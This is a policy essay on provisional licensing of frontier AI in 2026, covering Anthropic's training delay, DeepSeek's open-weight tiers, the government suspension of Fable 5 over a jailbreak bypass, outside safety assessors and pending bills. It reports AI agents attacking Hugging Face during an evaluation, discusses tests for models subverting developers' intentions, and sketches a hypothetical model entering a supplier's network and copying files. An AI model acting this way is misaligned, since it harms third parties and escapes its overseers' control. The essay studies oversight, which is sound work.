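On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pre-training (the long first stage of training) for its next flagship model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards first and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and acknowledged that smaller research projects were continuing and would make up some of the lost time.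 The delay was voluntary, since Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause nine months earlier. The company had also just raised $81.3 billion on the stock market, which probably made a delay easier to afford.

### DeepSeek's conditions for open weights

The Chinese company DeepSeek sells access to its models but also publishes their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can download and run these open-weight models, and nobody can recall the copies. In 2025, according to SCMP's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’*, the company was testing its models for severe dangers, but Chinese developers did not publish the results of such tests.

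On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of its AI risk management policy, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company assigns each unreleased model to one of three tiers in each area, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

| Tier | The model's ability in that area | Before DeepSeek publishes the weights |
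|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight models | The model passes the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above those models, but below the frontier | DeepSeek analyses the risk against its "red lines" and reduces it, and a committee approves |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | An assessment finds a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, DeepSeek keeps a written record, and the committee approves |

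DeepSeek can filter prompts and answers on its own servers, but these safeguards do not come with the weights. The company therefore tests every model without them before publishing it, as 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. This is a good rule because people who download the model will get it without the safeguards. For L2 models, the company will also consider releasing weights in stages, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*.

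The tiers depend on what other companies have released. If a rival publishes a stronger open-weight model, a DeepSeek model can drop from L2 to L1 without any change in what it can do. This is defensible if the first release was acceptable, because one more copy of an ability that is already public adds little danger. The Environmental Protection Agency registers copies of existing pesticides on similar reasoning. But in an industry where each company looks at the others, it is possible that nobody has checked whether the first release was acceptable.

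Supporters of open-weight models say defenders need them too. When Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on closed models misclassified some of its work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports this case, along with a letter in which more than 70 companies urged policymakers not to prohibit such models. Withholding weights can therefore hinder defenders, but a release that proves to be a mistake cannot be undone.

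Other Chinese developers had already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship model and that Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before release. As the title indicates, the government had already proposed export restrictions, so the companies may not have acted entirely voluntarily.

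### How these releases compare with provisional approval

A release that only the developer has approved is unregulated, but the developers' policies still contain several of the six parts of provisional approval.

The scope limits were the most developed part. OpenAI could restrict Astra's strongest tools to a small group while selling the rest of the model widely, and it could change those terms at any time. A drug regulator has much less control over what doctors prescribe. The entry standard was weaker because each company decided whether its own safeguards were good enough.

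In 2025 the developers named an open question, whether the model had crossed a threshold, but set no date for answering it. The question of whether the safeguards would hold mattered more, and OpenAI came closer to a proper study of it in November 2026. It signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is to send a team of six for four months to assess four claims:

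- training did not reward the models for subverting their developers' intentions;
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- the models have not attempted it during internal use;
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish two reports. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

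The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outsiders the same access as employees. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused, so readers would know that something was missing. Even after an unfavourable report, a model would stay on the market unless OpenAI chose to withdraw it.

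Apart from what governments could order, the developer also decided when to end permission. It could do so very quickly for models on its own computers. Control Room's 35 seconds is far shorter than the two years the FDA took with Avastin, but it counts only from when a stop is ordered. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, which had begun on 11 July. Once a model's weights are published, nobody can end their use.

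### The developers as judges of their own evidence

The developers have a reasonable case for setting their own conditions. They have the models, the test results and the staff who understand them, and they can change a rule within days of an incident. An outside regulator would have had trouble writing better rules in advance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus for such rules and notes that most AI risk standards were written for narrower systems. The pauses and delays also put the companies at some disadvantage, so the conditions did constrain them.

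Ziosi and colleagues add, however, that the developers' emerging practices often conflict with established risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's policy scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most of the companies could have done much better by copying their peers, since a policy that combined the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

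Many policies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including pausing development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision. Seven of the twelve policies scored zero on internal audit. These scores measure what companies wrote in 2025, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy. But outsiders can't hold a company to a policy that leaves every important decision to the company's judgement.

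The people who judge the safety evidence work for the company that profits if the model is released. DeepSeek's committee must have at least seven members, drawn from its management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it invites outside experts only when necessary. 刘 doubts that companies will keep such commitments when they conflict with commercial interests. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest because it both licensed reactors and promoted the industry, but it had to defend its decisions at public hearings and in court.

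Amodei does not think voluntary measures are enough. In the essay announcing Anthropic's delay, he argued that the only way to get every company to comply was to put the rules into law.

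## Government powers over the release of AI models in 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring developers to get permission before releasing an AI model. But that summer, the US government used export controls to force Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 off the market, and it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June, after Anthropic announced in April that its model Mythos was unusually good at finding flaws in software. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

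The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers find out whether a model is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, and public release may come later still. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

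The order sets no date by which the government must give its view of a model, and no procedure to follow if the tests go badly. It also covers only cyber abilities, so it would not apply to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon unless the model was also good at hacking. Developers' own policies deal with biological weapons as well.

Section 3 of the order states that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limits only what officials can do under that section and leaves their other legal powers unchanged, so it does not rule out the government blocking a model. The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the arrangement voluntary in form, but noted that it was the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier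 models before release.

### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a model of this class. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards for general use. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems.

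The US government had already tested Fable 5 before launch. According to *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic had warned at launch that narrower bypasses probably existed.

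Researchers at Amazon found a way to get the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how a vulnerability could be exploited. The government learned of their report, and on 12 June it ordered Anthropic, under export-control law, to stop every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

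The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic inferred what the government was probably worried about and argued that the bypass was minor. Its later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), reports that all eight other models Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much less capable Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also argued that if one narrow bypass were enough to justify recalling a model, no frontier developer could release anything.

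The second argument is strong, since no developer knows how to make a model that resists every bypass. The first is harder to judge, because Anthropic was losing sales every day of the suspension and the government published no evidence that could be used to check the company's account.

### The government's reasons

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the administration cited national security, saying hostile actors might bypass the models' safeguards and misuse them. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that he hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and that Fable would return to general release as soon as possible (InfoQ, 2026). Some reports, which relied on anonymous sources, suggested that officials feared a group linked to China would use the bypass to reach Mythos.

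There is a reasonable case for what the government did. On the evening of 12 June, officials may not have known how far the bypass went. A serious cyberattack can do irreversible damage, while most users of Fable 5 could switch to another model for a few weeks. American health agencies reasoned similarly when they paused the Janssen vaccine in 2021, but they told the public what they had found.

Export controls were also poorly suited to the purpose. The directive covered only foreign nationals, so American criminals could legally have kept using the models while harmless foreign users could not. Everyone lost access only because Anthropic had no way to tell which users were foreign nationals. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls and advised developers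 to consider whether they needed a way to check nationality.

### The return of Fable 5

The government relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, by Bove's count. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day, after a 19-day absence.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. According to Anthropic's figures, the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

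If the centre thought the old safeguards were that strong, it is unclear why the model had to go offline for almost three weeks. The centre may have reached this view only after retesting them. The 99% figure doesn't settle much either, because it measures resistance to a technique that Anthropic already knew about and had trained the classifier to catch. It gives little indication of how well the model would resist a new technique.

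Anthropic made four commitments when the controls ended:

- to give government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards;
- to tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the deal slightly differently. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, he said the company had agreed to detect and address security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity, and that an export licence would then no longer be required. These are effectively post-approval duties, but neither account gives a date for a new evaluation or a consequence for missing one.

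Anthropic also proposed a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score how far the method takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much skill it needs and how easily others could find it. An agreed scale would have been useful on 12 June, when the government had no public standard for deciding whether a jailbreak justified a recall. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure, so someone other than the developers should probably set the thresholds.

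### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, but only to a small group of partners. It said the government had requested this limit and knew who the partners were. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No law or published rule required OpenAI to wait those twelve days, though it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

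The agencies finished the voluntary framework by 1 August, on schedule. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the White House briefed companies on 4 August. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers of open-source models were mostly left out of the preview. Groups from both left and right asked the government to publish the text.

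It had still not done so by 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* for Lawfare, a national security law site. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction could directly affect safety, since Britain's institute had helped test Fable 5 before its launch.

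The government has a good reason to keep the tests secret. If developers knew the tasks, they could train a model to do badly on just those, and attackers could learn which abilities worry officials most. But this doesn't explain why the procedure has to be secret too, since a government can publish its deadlines and appeal process without revealing the test questions.

### What was missing from the arrangement

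The government had two powers that drug regulators often lack when they approve a product provisionally. It could tightly limit a model's use, because developers control who can use models that run on the developers' own computers. It could also end use quickly. Fable 5 went offline three days after release, while the FDA took much longer to end its contested drug approvals.

The entry standard was much weaker. The classified test is used to select models for closer review, not to establish whether they are safe enough to release. Only the companies and officials who have read the framework know whether it includes a standard for release.

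The government also did not say what evidence was missing, whereas the FDA, in its letter approving tarlatamab, told Amgen which trial it had to run. Anthropic received a letter that did not explain what was wrong, so it had to find out through talks with officials what would get the suspension of its model lifted. Those talks had no deadline, so in principle the suspension could have lasted indefinitely.

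Anthropic had no clear way to appeal and got its models back by negotiating in private. When the FDA revoked hydroxychloroquine's emergency authorization, it at least published its reasons, so outside scientists could check them.

Officials who test AI models also lack the kind of published standard that helped the FDA resist White House pressure over COVID-19 vaccines, and their position has weakened. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the Commerce Department's testing centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring more influence and money to the centre, which has $10 million a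 year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

### Criticism from two sides

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes an "FDA for AI", but it thought this arrangement might be even worse. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse Than an "FDA For AI"*, Londoño (2026) argues that an agency created by Congress has to give public reasons, decide on technical grounds and allow appeals. The White House had done little of this. He calls the result a "licensing system in disguise", which an administration could use against companies it dislikes.

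The fear of favouritism had some basis. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. That history doesn't prove that the June directive was retaliation, and Amazon's report gave the government an independent reason to act.

Londoño also claims that companies which refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The Fable case is weak support for this, because Anthropic took part in testing before the launch and lost its model anyway. A developer could draw the more worrying conclusion that cooperation offers no protection. But Politico reported that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted, which may have mattered more than whether the company took part in testing.

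The left-leaning Center for American Progress also calls the system de facto licensing. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another president might have done the same, but it objects to one person holding this power in secret. A president could, for example, give one political party early access to a new model before an election. The center wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president.

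In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic similarly said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process, set out in law and based on technical facts.

### Laws and bills

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Act doesn't require developers to get approval before release, but those with the most capable general-purpose models must test them and reduce serious risks.

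The most detailed proposal in Congress was the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in June. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes its main terms. Three senators were negotiating a separate bill, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). In October, Anthropic began circulating its own draft bill, The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

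| | Evidence before release | Outside review | Power to stop a model | Role of the courts | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | Government tests | None in the order itself | No enforceable rights | In effect |
| EU AI Act | Developer's own tests and risk reduction | The Commission can evaluate the model | The Commission can require restriction, withdrawal or recall | EU courts can review fines | In force |
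| FRONTIER Act | Safety assessments | Independent audits | Emergency order by the Commerce Secretary | — | House bill under revision |
| Senate draft | Under negotiation | Under negotiation | Government could block models it judged unsafe | Company could sue in federal court | Talks had stalled by late September |
| Anthropic's draft | Tests, with findings made public | Independent evaluation | Government could block release or use | A judge must approve first | Proposed to lawmakers |

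The dash means that Crowell & Moring's summary does not cover that point. The table has no column for expiry because, under these measures as described, a developer may release its model unless the government intervenes, so there is no permission that could expire.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk" before stepping in. Anthropic's draft would require an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, and a judge would have to agree. If Anthropic's account of the Fable bypass is right, the government could not have met either standard in June.

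Both standards suit a clear emergency. They help much less when the tests cannot show whether a model is dangerous, because a government could then hardly prove that a catastrophe is imminent, and the model would stay on the market.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order could restrict a model's development or its use inside the company, as well as its release, so it could apply to cases like the attack on Hugging Face. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

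The Senate negotiators wanted to give developers a duty of care to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophes, but they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, said developers had to work with government experts. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that by 29 September it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November election.

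Other proposals were stricter. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. It is the only one of these bills that would prohibit release by default. Representative Ted Lieu planned to push a bill that would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

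Meanwhile the administration relied on voluntary promises. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed an accord with the White House in September. On 3 December they agreed to deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The deadlines make it easier to notice a company that has done nothing, but each company hires its own auditor, and the accord has no legal force.

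The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and the new members were due to take their seats in January 2027. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) that House Republicans hoped to pass an AI bill, co-written by Obernolte, before January. The bill would give a federal centre for AI standards $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times what the existing centre receives.

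Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. President Trump, who has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces", could still veto any bill the new Congress passes.

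## Whether a provisional licence could govern frontier AI

Most of the AI bills before Congress in late 2026 would let a developer release a model unless the government stepped in. Under a licensing system, the developer would have to wait for permission. Since at least 2017, people have proposed an agency that would approve AI systems much as the FDA approves drugs. The idea gained much more support in 2023, but the debate has mostly been about models that have already passed their safety tests. A provisional licence would be easier to get, but it would expire unless the developer produced more evidence.

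### The licensing debate

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) makes a detailed case for licensing frontier models. The group of 24 included staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper argues that frontier models are hard to control because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a released model can fail, and copies can spread quickly. Because fines only punish a company after the fact, it suggests that governments might require a licence to release such a model widely, and perhaps to develop one.

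"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" (2023) argued that licensing was justified only for activities that could cause large-scale harm and that other rules could not handle. It said licensing might be excessive for the models of 2023. By 2026, developers were saying that they could not rule out such harm.

The paper also sketches something close to provisional approval, for models whose tests reveal no severe risk but leave "notable uncertainty". A developer could release such a model with extra limits on who receives its weights and monitor it carefully for a period such as twelve months. If no clear evidence of severe risk emerged, the model could then count as posing none. This is the reverse of expiry by default, because a lack of evidence favours the developer, even if the search for evidence was weak. Under the same rule, a drug regulator would give full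 approval to any provisionally approved drug that was not shown to be ineffective within a year.

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) came out of a meeting of former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists. Its main argument for requiring approval before release is that it makes firms produce evidence. Drug companies learned a great deal about how their products work because they could not sell them otherwise. AI companies have no such reason to study their models, and some reason not to disclose what they find.

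The institute adds that a regulator's power over a company is greatest just before a product goes on sale and drops sharply afterwards. This is a problem for provisional approval, which lets the company provide some of the evidence after sales begin. An expiry date helps because the company needs approval again a few months later.

Many participants answered "No, at least not in that exact form" when asked whether AI needs its own FDA. They thought the FDA's approach suited particular applications better than general-purpose models, whose uses nobody can list in advance. They also wanted companies to prove that their products do some good. Debates about AI safety often skip this, but a regulator needs to measure a model's benefits to know what people lose by waiting for it.

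*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a full scheme, based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new aircraft. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which no model had reached when the proposal was published. Before training, the developer would have to predict how capable the model would be at several points during training. If the model turned out more capable than predicted, the developer would have to revise its estimates and possibly tighten security, and the regulator could pause the training. Meanwhile, the developer and the regulator would agree on a list of safety requirements and a test for each. The developer could release the model only after meeting every requirement.

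Aircraft regulators can list the conditions an aircraft must meet. Emergency lights, for example, must work for at least ten minutes after a landing, and the Airbus A380 had to meet 32 extra conditions because of its unusual features. Nobody has a comparable list for frontier AI, and *Certified Safe* calls demonstrating safety perhaps the most troubling difficulty. The scheme is therefore full approval, and it would stall while evidence of safety was lacking. Its checks on training would also be useful under a provisional licence, because a developer that badly mispredicts its own model probably doesn't understand it well enough to be trusted with the next stage.

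### Four conditions for approval

Carpenter and Ezell examined the conditions that make approval work for drugs and asked whether frontier AI is similar enough for it to work there too. Four of those conditions matter most for a provisional licence.

The regulator has to be able to identify the product. A drug is a particular molecule, so researchers can combine evidence from thousands of patients who took it. Developers and customers can change what an AI model can do by training it a little more or connecting it to new tools, so a test of last month's version may be a poor guide to this month's. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, a regulator could manage this by licensing one version with one set of tools and requiring a new review for any change that adds abilities. Controlling changes is much harder once other people have their own copies of the model.

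For a provisional licence to work, the harms have to be measurable, and AI meets this condition only in part. Testers can count how often a model's safeguards fail or how often it does something its user did not authorise, but they can't measure the chance of a catastrophe this way. They also mostly look for dangers that someone has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

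The regulator also has to be able to see the testing. Drug trials involve hospitals, patients and public funders, so they are hard to hide, while an AI company can test a model privately and report only the results it likes. Close supervision is possible but takes a lot of people; American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. A regulator that knows a study is missing may still not get it. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies.

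Finally, a provisional licence works better when there are few firms to oversee. Fairly few firms train leading models, because training one is very expensive, and the large data centres it takes are hard to conceal. But the cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly. *Certified Safe* notes that a model from late 2023 outperformed the best model of 2021 with one-fortieth as many parameters. A rule that covers only the largest training runs will therefore miss more and more models with abilities that once seemed dangerous.

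Carpenter and Ezell suspect that the conditions for approving frontier AI do not exist yet, but they don't treat this as permanent. When American drug regulators started in 1906, they could only act against products already on sale. They got the power to review new drugs before sale in the 1930s. For now, the conditions hold best for a model that a large company runs on its own computers, so a provisional licence should be tried there first.

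### A licence for a hosted model

The following licence is invented. Suppose a company wants to sell a model that writes software and operates computers for its customers. Tests can't rule out that the model could help with a serious cyberattack or would sometimes do more than a user had authorised.

| Part | Terms of the licence |
|---|---|
| Entry standard | An outside evaluator has attacked the safeguards for four weeks without finding a general way around them. The company has evidence of a real benefit, such as faster repair of security flaws, and has passed a shutdown drill. |
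| Scope limit | The company may serve 10,000 users whose identities it has checked. The model may work only on systems that the customer controls. |
| Missing evidence | In the first study, the evaluator hides 300 simulated attacks in the live service to see whether the company notices them. In the second, it checks 30,000 randomly chosen sessions for actions that the user did not authorise. |
| Deadline | The evaluator reports by day 70, and the regulator decides by day 85. |
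| Responsible party | The company pays for the studies and supplies the data. The regulator chooses the evaluator. |
| End of permission | The licence expires on day 90. Certain incidents suspend it immediately. |

Both studies need real users. The attack study tests whether the company can spot an attacker among thousands of ordinary customers, and the session study examines how the model behaves outside a test. If laboratory tests could answer these questions, the regulator should wait for the results, because nobody would be exposed to the model in the meantime.

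The numbers come from the rule of three, used earlier for drug side effects. If the company catches all 300 attacks, it would probably miss fewer than 1% in the long run. If the evaluator finds no unauthorised action in 30,000 sessions, the true rate is probably below one in 10,000.

The evaluator would need enough access, money and time to do more than a superficial check, as Anderljung and colleagues recommend for outside scrutiny in general. Because it would read customers' work, customers would have to agree to this when they signed up. People with secrets to protect might stay away, which would leave less evidence of how the model behaves in sensitive jobs.

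The company would have to report any of these incidents within 24 hours and stop the affected service at once:

- the model enters a computer system without authorisation;
- someone finds a method that defeats the safeguards for many kinds of dangerous request;
- someone steals the weights, or may have done so.

If the regulator ordered a shutdown, the company would have five minutes to cut off every user, including its own staff. The regulator would test this with unannounced drills. Anderljung and colleagues point out that some uses make a sudden shutdown dangerous, so the licence would forbid using the model to run systems like power grids or ambulance dispatch, where the regulator might hesitate to switch it off.

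After any suspension, the regulator would have ten days to publish its reasons, and the company could appeal to a court while the model remained suspended. Anthropic had neither protection when the government forced Fable 5 off the market in June 2026.

### A good result, a missed deadline and an incident

Suppose first that both studies go well. The evaluator reports on day 70 that the company caught every simulated attack and that no session in the study included an unauthorised action. If each customer runs one session a day, there could still be about one unauthorised action a day across the service, or ten a day with ten times as many users. That may be acceptable if the typical result is a deleted file. The regulator could then allow 100,000 users for another 90 days and ask for a study of 300,000 sessions. As with the speed limit in the economic models, each expansion has to follow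 from something the regulator has learned.

The model still would not have full approval, because 90 days without a disaster are very weak evidence about rare ones.

Now suppose the company changes how the model uses its tools on day 50, to fix a fault. The sessions already checked come from a version no longer on sale, so the evaluator has to start again and can't report in time. On day 90 the licence ends and 10,000 customers lose the product. This is harsh on a company that was right to fix the fault. But if a change to the model automatically brought more time, a company that expected bad results could keep making changes to delay the report.

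The session study can't continue without users, so the regulator could let 1,000 of them keep using the model free of charge as research participants. At one session a day each, they would supply the 30,000 sessions in a month. The company would have no sales until it finished the study, so it would have a good reason to finish quickly.

The customers would probably ask the regulator to extend the licence anyway. Japan's health ministry gave HeartSheet's maker three extra years when its study ran late. The law could prevent this by allowing a single extension of two weeks, and only when the company has submitted its evidence and the regulator is running late.

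In the last case, a customer asks the model on day 30 to test the security of its network. The model follows a connection into a supplier's network and copies some files. The company's monitoring detects this three hours later, and staff shut the service down within five minutes. The regulator suspends the licence, publishes its findings and eventually lets the service return without network tools.

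Noticing the problem took nearly all of the three hours and five minutes. OpenAI had the same detection problem, on a larger scale, with the attack on Hugging Face. A fast shutdown is of little use if a company doesn't know it needs one, so the attack study probably matters more than the drills. Either way, the supplier can't regain its secrecy.

All this depends on the company reporting the incident. *Certified Safe* recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers in AI companies. This would help because an employee may be outsiders' only source of information about an incident on the company's own machines.

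### No agreed confirmatory study

The two studies in the example answer narrow questions. Neither would show that the model can't contribute to a catastrophe, and nobody has designed a study that would. A model could pass both and still be dangerous in a way the evaluator didn't think to look for. Similarly, some heart drugs once corrected patients' irregular heartbeats but increased their risk of death.

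The best reply is that a study can be useful without proving a model safe, as long as the results could be bad and the regulator would act if they were. Good drug trials did not exist before drug regulation either. The two developed together, partly because companies that needed approval had to find ways to measure what their products did. The AI Now Institute expects an approval requirement to have a similar effect on AI.

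I find this convincing for a small release but not for a large one. A regulator doesn't learn much about other dangers when a model passes more narrow studies, so at some point the regulator would have no good evidence for raising the cap again. The model might then stay on a provisional licence for as long as anyone used it.

### Studies slower than new models

Completed confirmatory studies of cancer drugs took a median of 3.4 years. AI companies replace their products much faster. In 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra ten or eleven weeks apart. In 2024, *Certified Safe* had assumed a new generation every one to two years. Even a 90-day study could end after the company had replaced the model being studied.

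AI studies can be much faster than drug trials. A cancer researcher has to wait to see how long patients live, while 10,000 users can produce 30,000 sessions in three days. Checking the sessions takes longer than collecting them. Some harms take years to appear, such as people losing skills because they rely on a model. A regulator would have to study those separately, following the same users from one model to the next.

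Frequent releases also create a loophole. A company could get a provisional licence for one model, replace it before the studies were done, and repeat this with each new model, so that it always had a product on sale without ever finishing a study. The regulator could close the loophole by capping the total number of users across a company's provisional models, and by refusing new licences while any of the company's studies were overdue.

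### Harm before release

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, when there was no release for a regulator to approve. Companies also use their best models internally for months, and thieves could steal a model before a regulator licenses it. British regulators could review a reactor's design before anything dangerous was built, but an AI developer has to run a model to find out what it can do.

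The licence could start earlier, as Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023. They gave two precedents. Experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before anyone can test them, and laboratories that keep certain dangerous microbes have to register and accept inspections. An AI developer might similarly need permission before a very large training run, with conditions on security, internet access and internal use.

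The earlier start has two drawbacks. Officials would be supervising research, most of which is harmless, and they would have trouble enforcing the rules. A large training run is visible from its use of chips and electricity, but *Certified Safe* warns that a company could secretly use a finished model internally. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that the earlier start is worth these drawbacks for the most capable models.

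### Weights that cannot be recalled

A provisional licence works only if someone can end it. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the licence's expiry has no effect on the copies, and anyone who has one can remove the safeguards.

A regulator could therefore refuse to grant provisional licences for open weights, and let the developer offer the model only as a hosted service until the safety evidence was available. Anderljung and colleagues similarly argue that developers should withhold the weights until publishing them appears sufficiently safe. Trusted researchers could get access in the meantime.

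Withholding open-weight models until there is evidence that they are safe has drawbacks. Defenders sometimes need these models, as Hugging Face did when it investigated the attack. Open models also let small companies and universities do research without depending on a few large firms. And because no one knows how to show that a frontier model is safe, the wait could be permanent.

A regulator could reduce these drawbacks by comparing each model with what is already available. Anderljung and colleagues argue that an ability should count as dangerous only if it significantly adds to what people could do without the model. By that test, older and weaker models could be published freely, and the delay would apply only to models near the frontier. The delay would give defenders some time to prepare, but probably not much, because smaller models catch up quickly.

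### Rivals abroad

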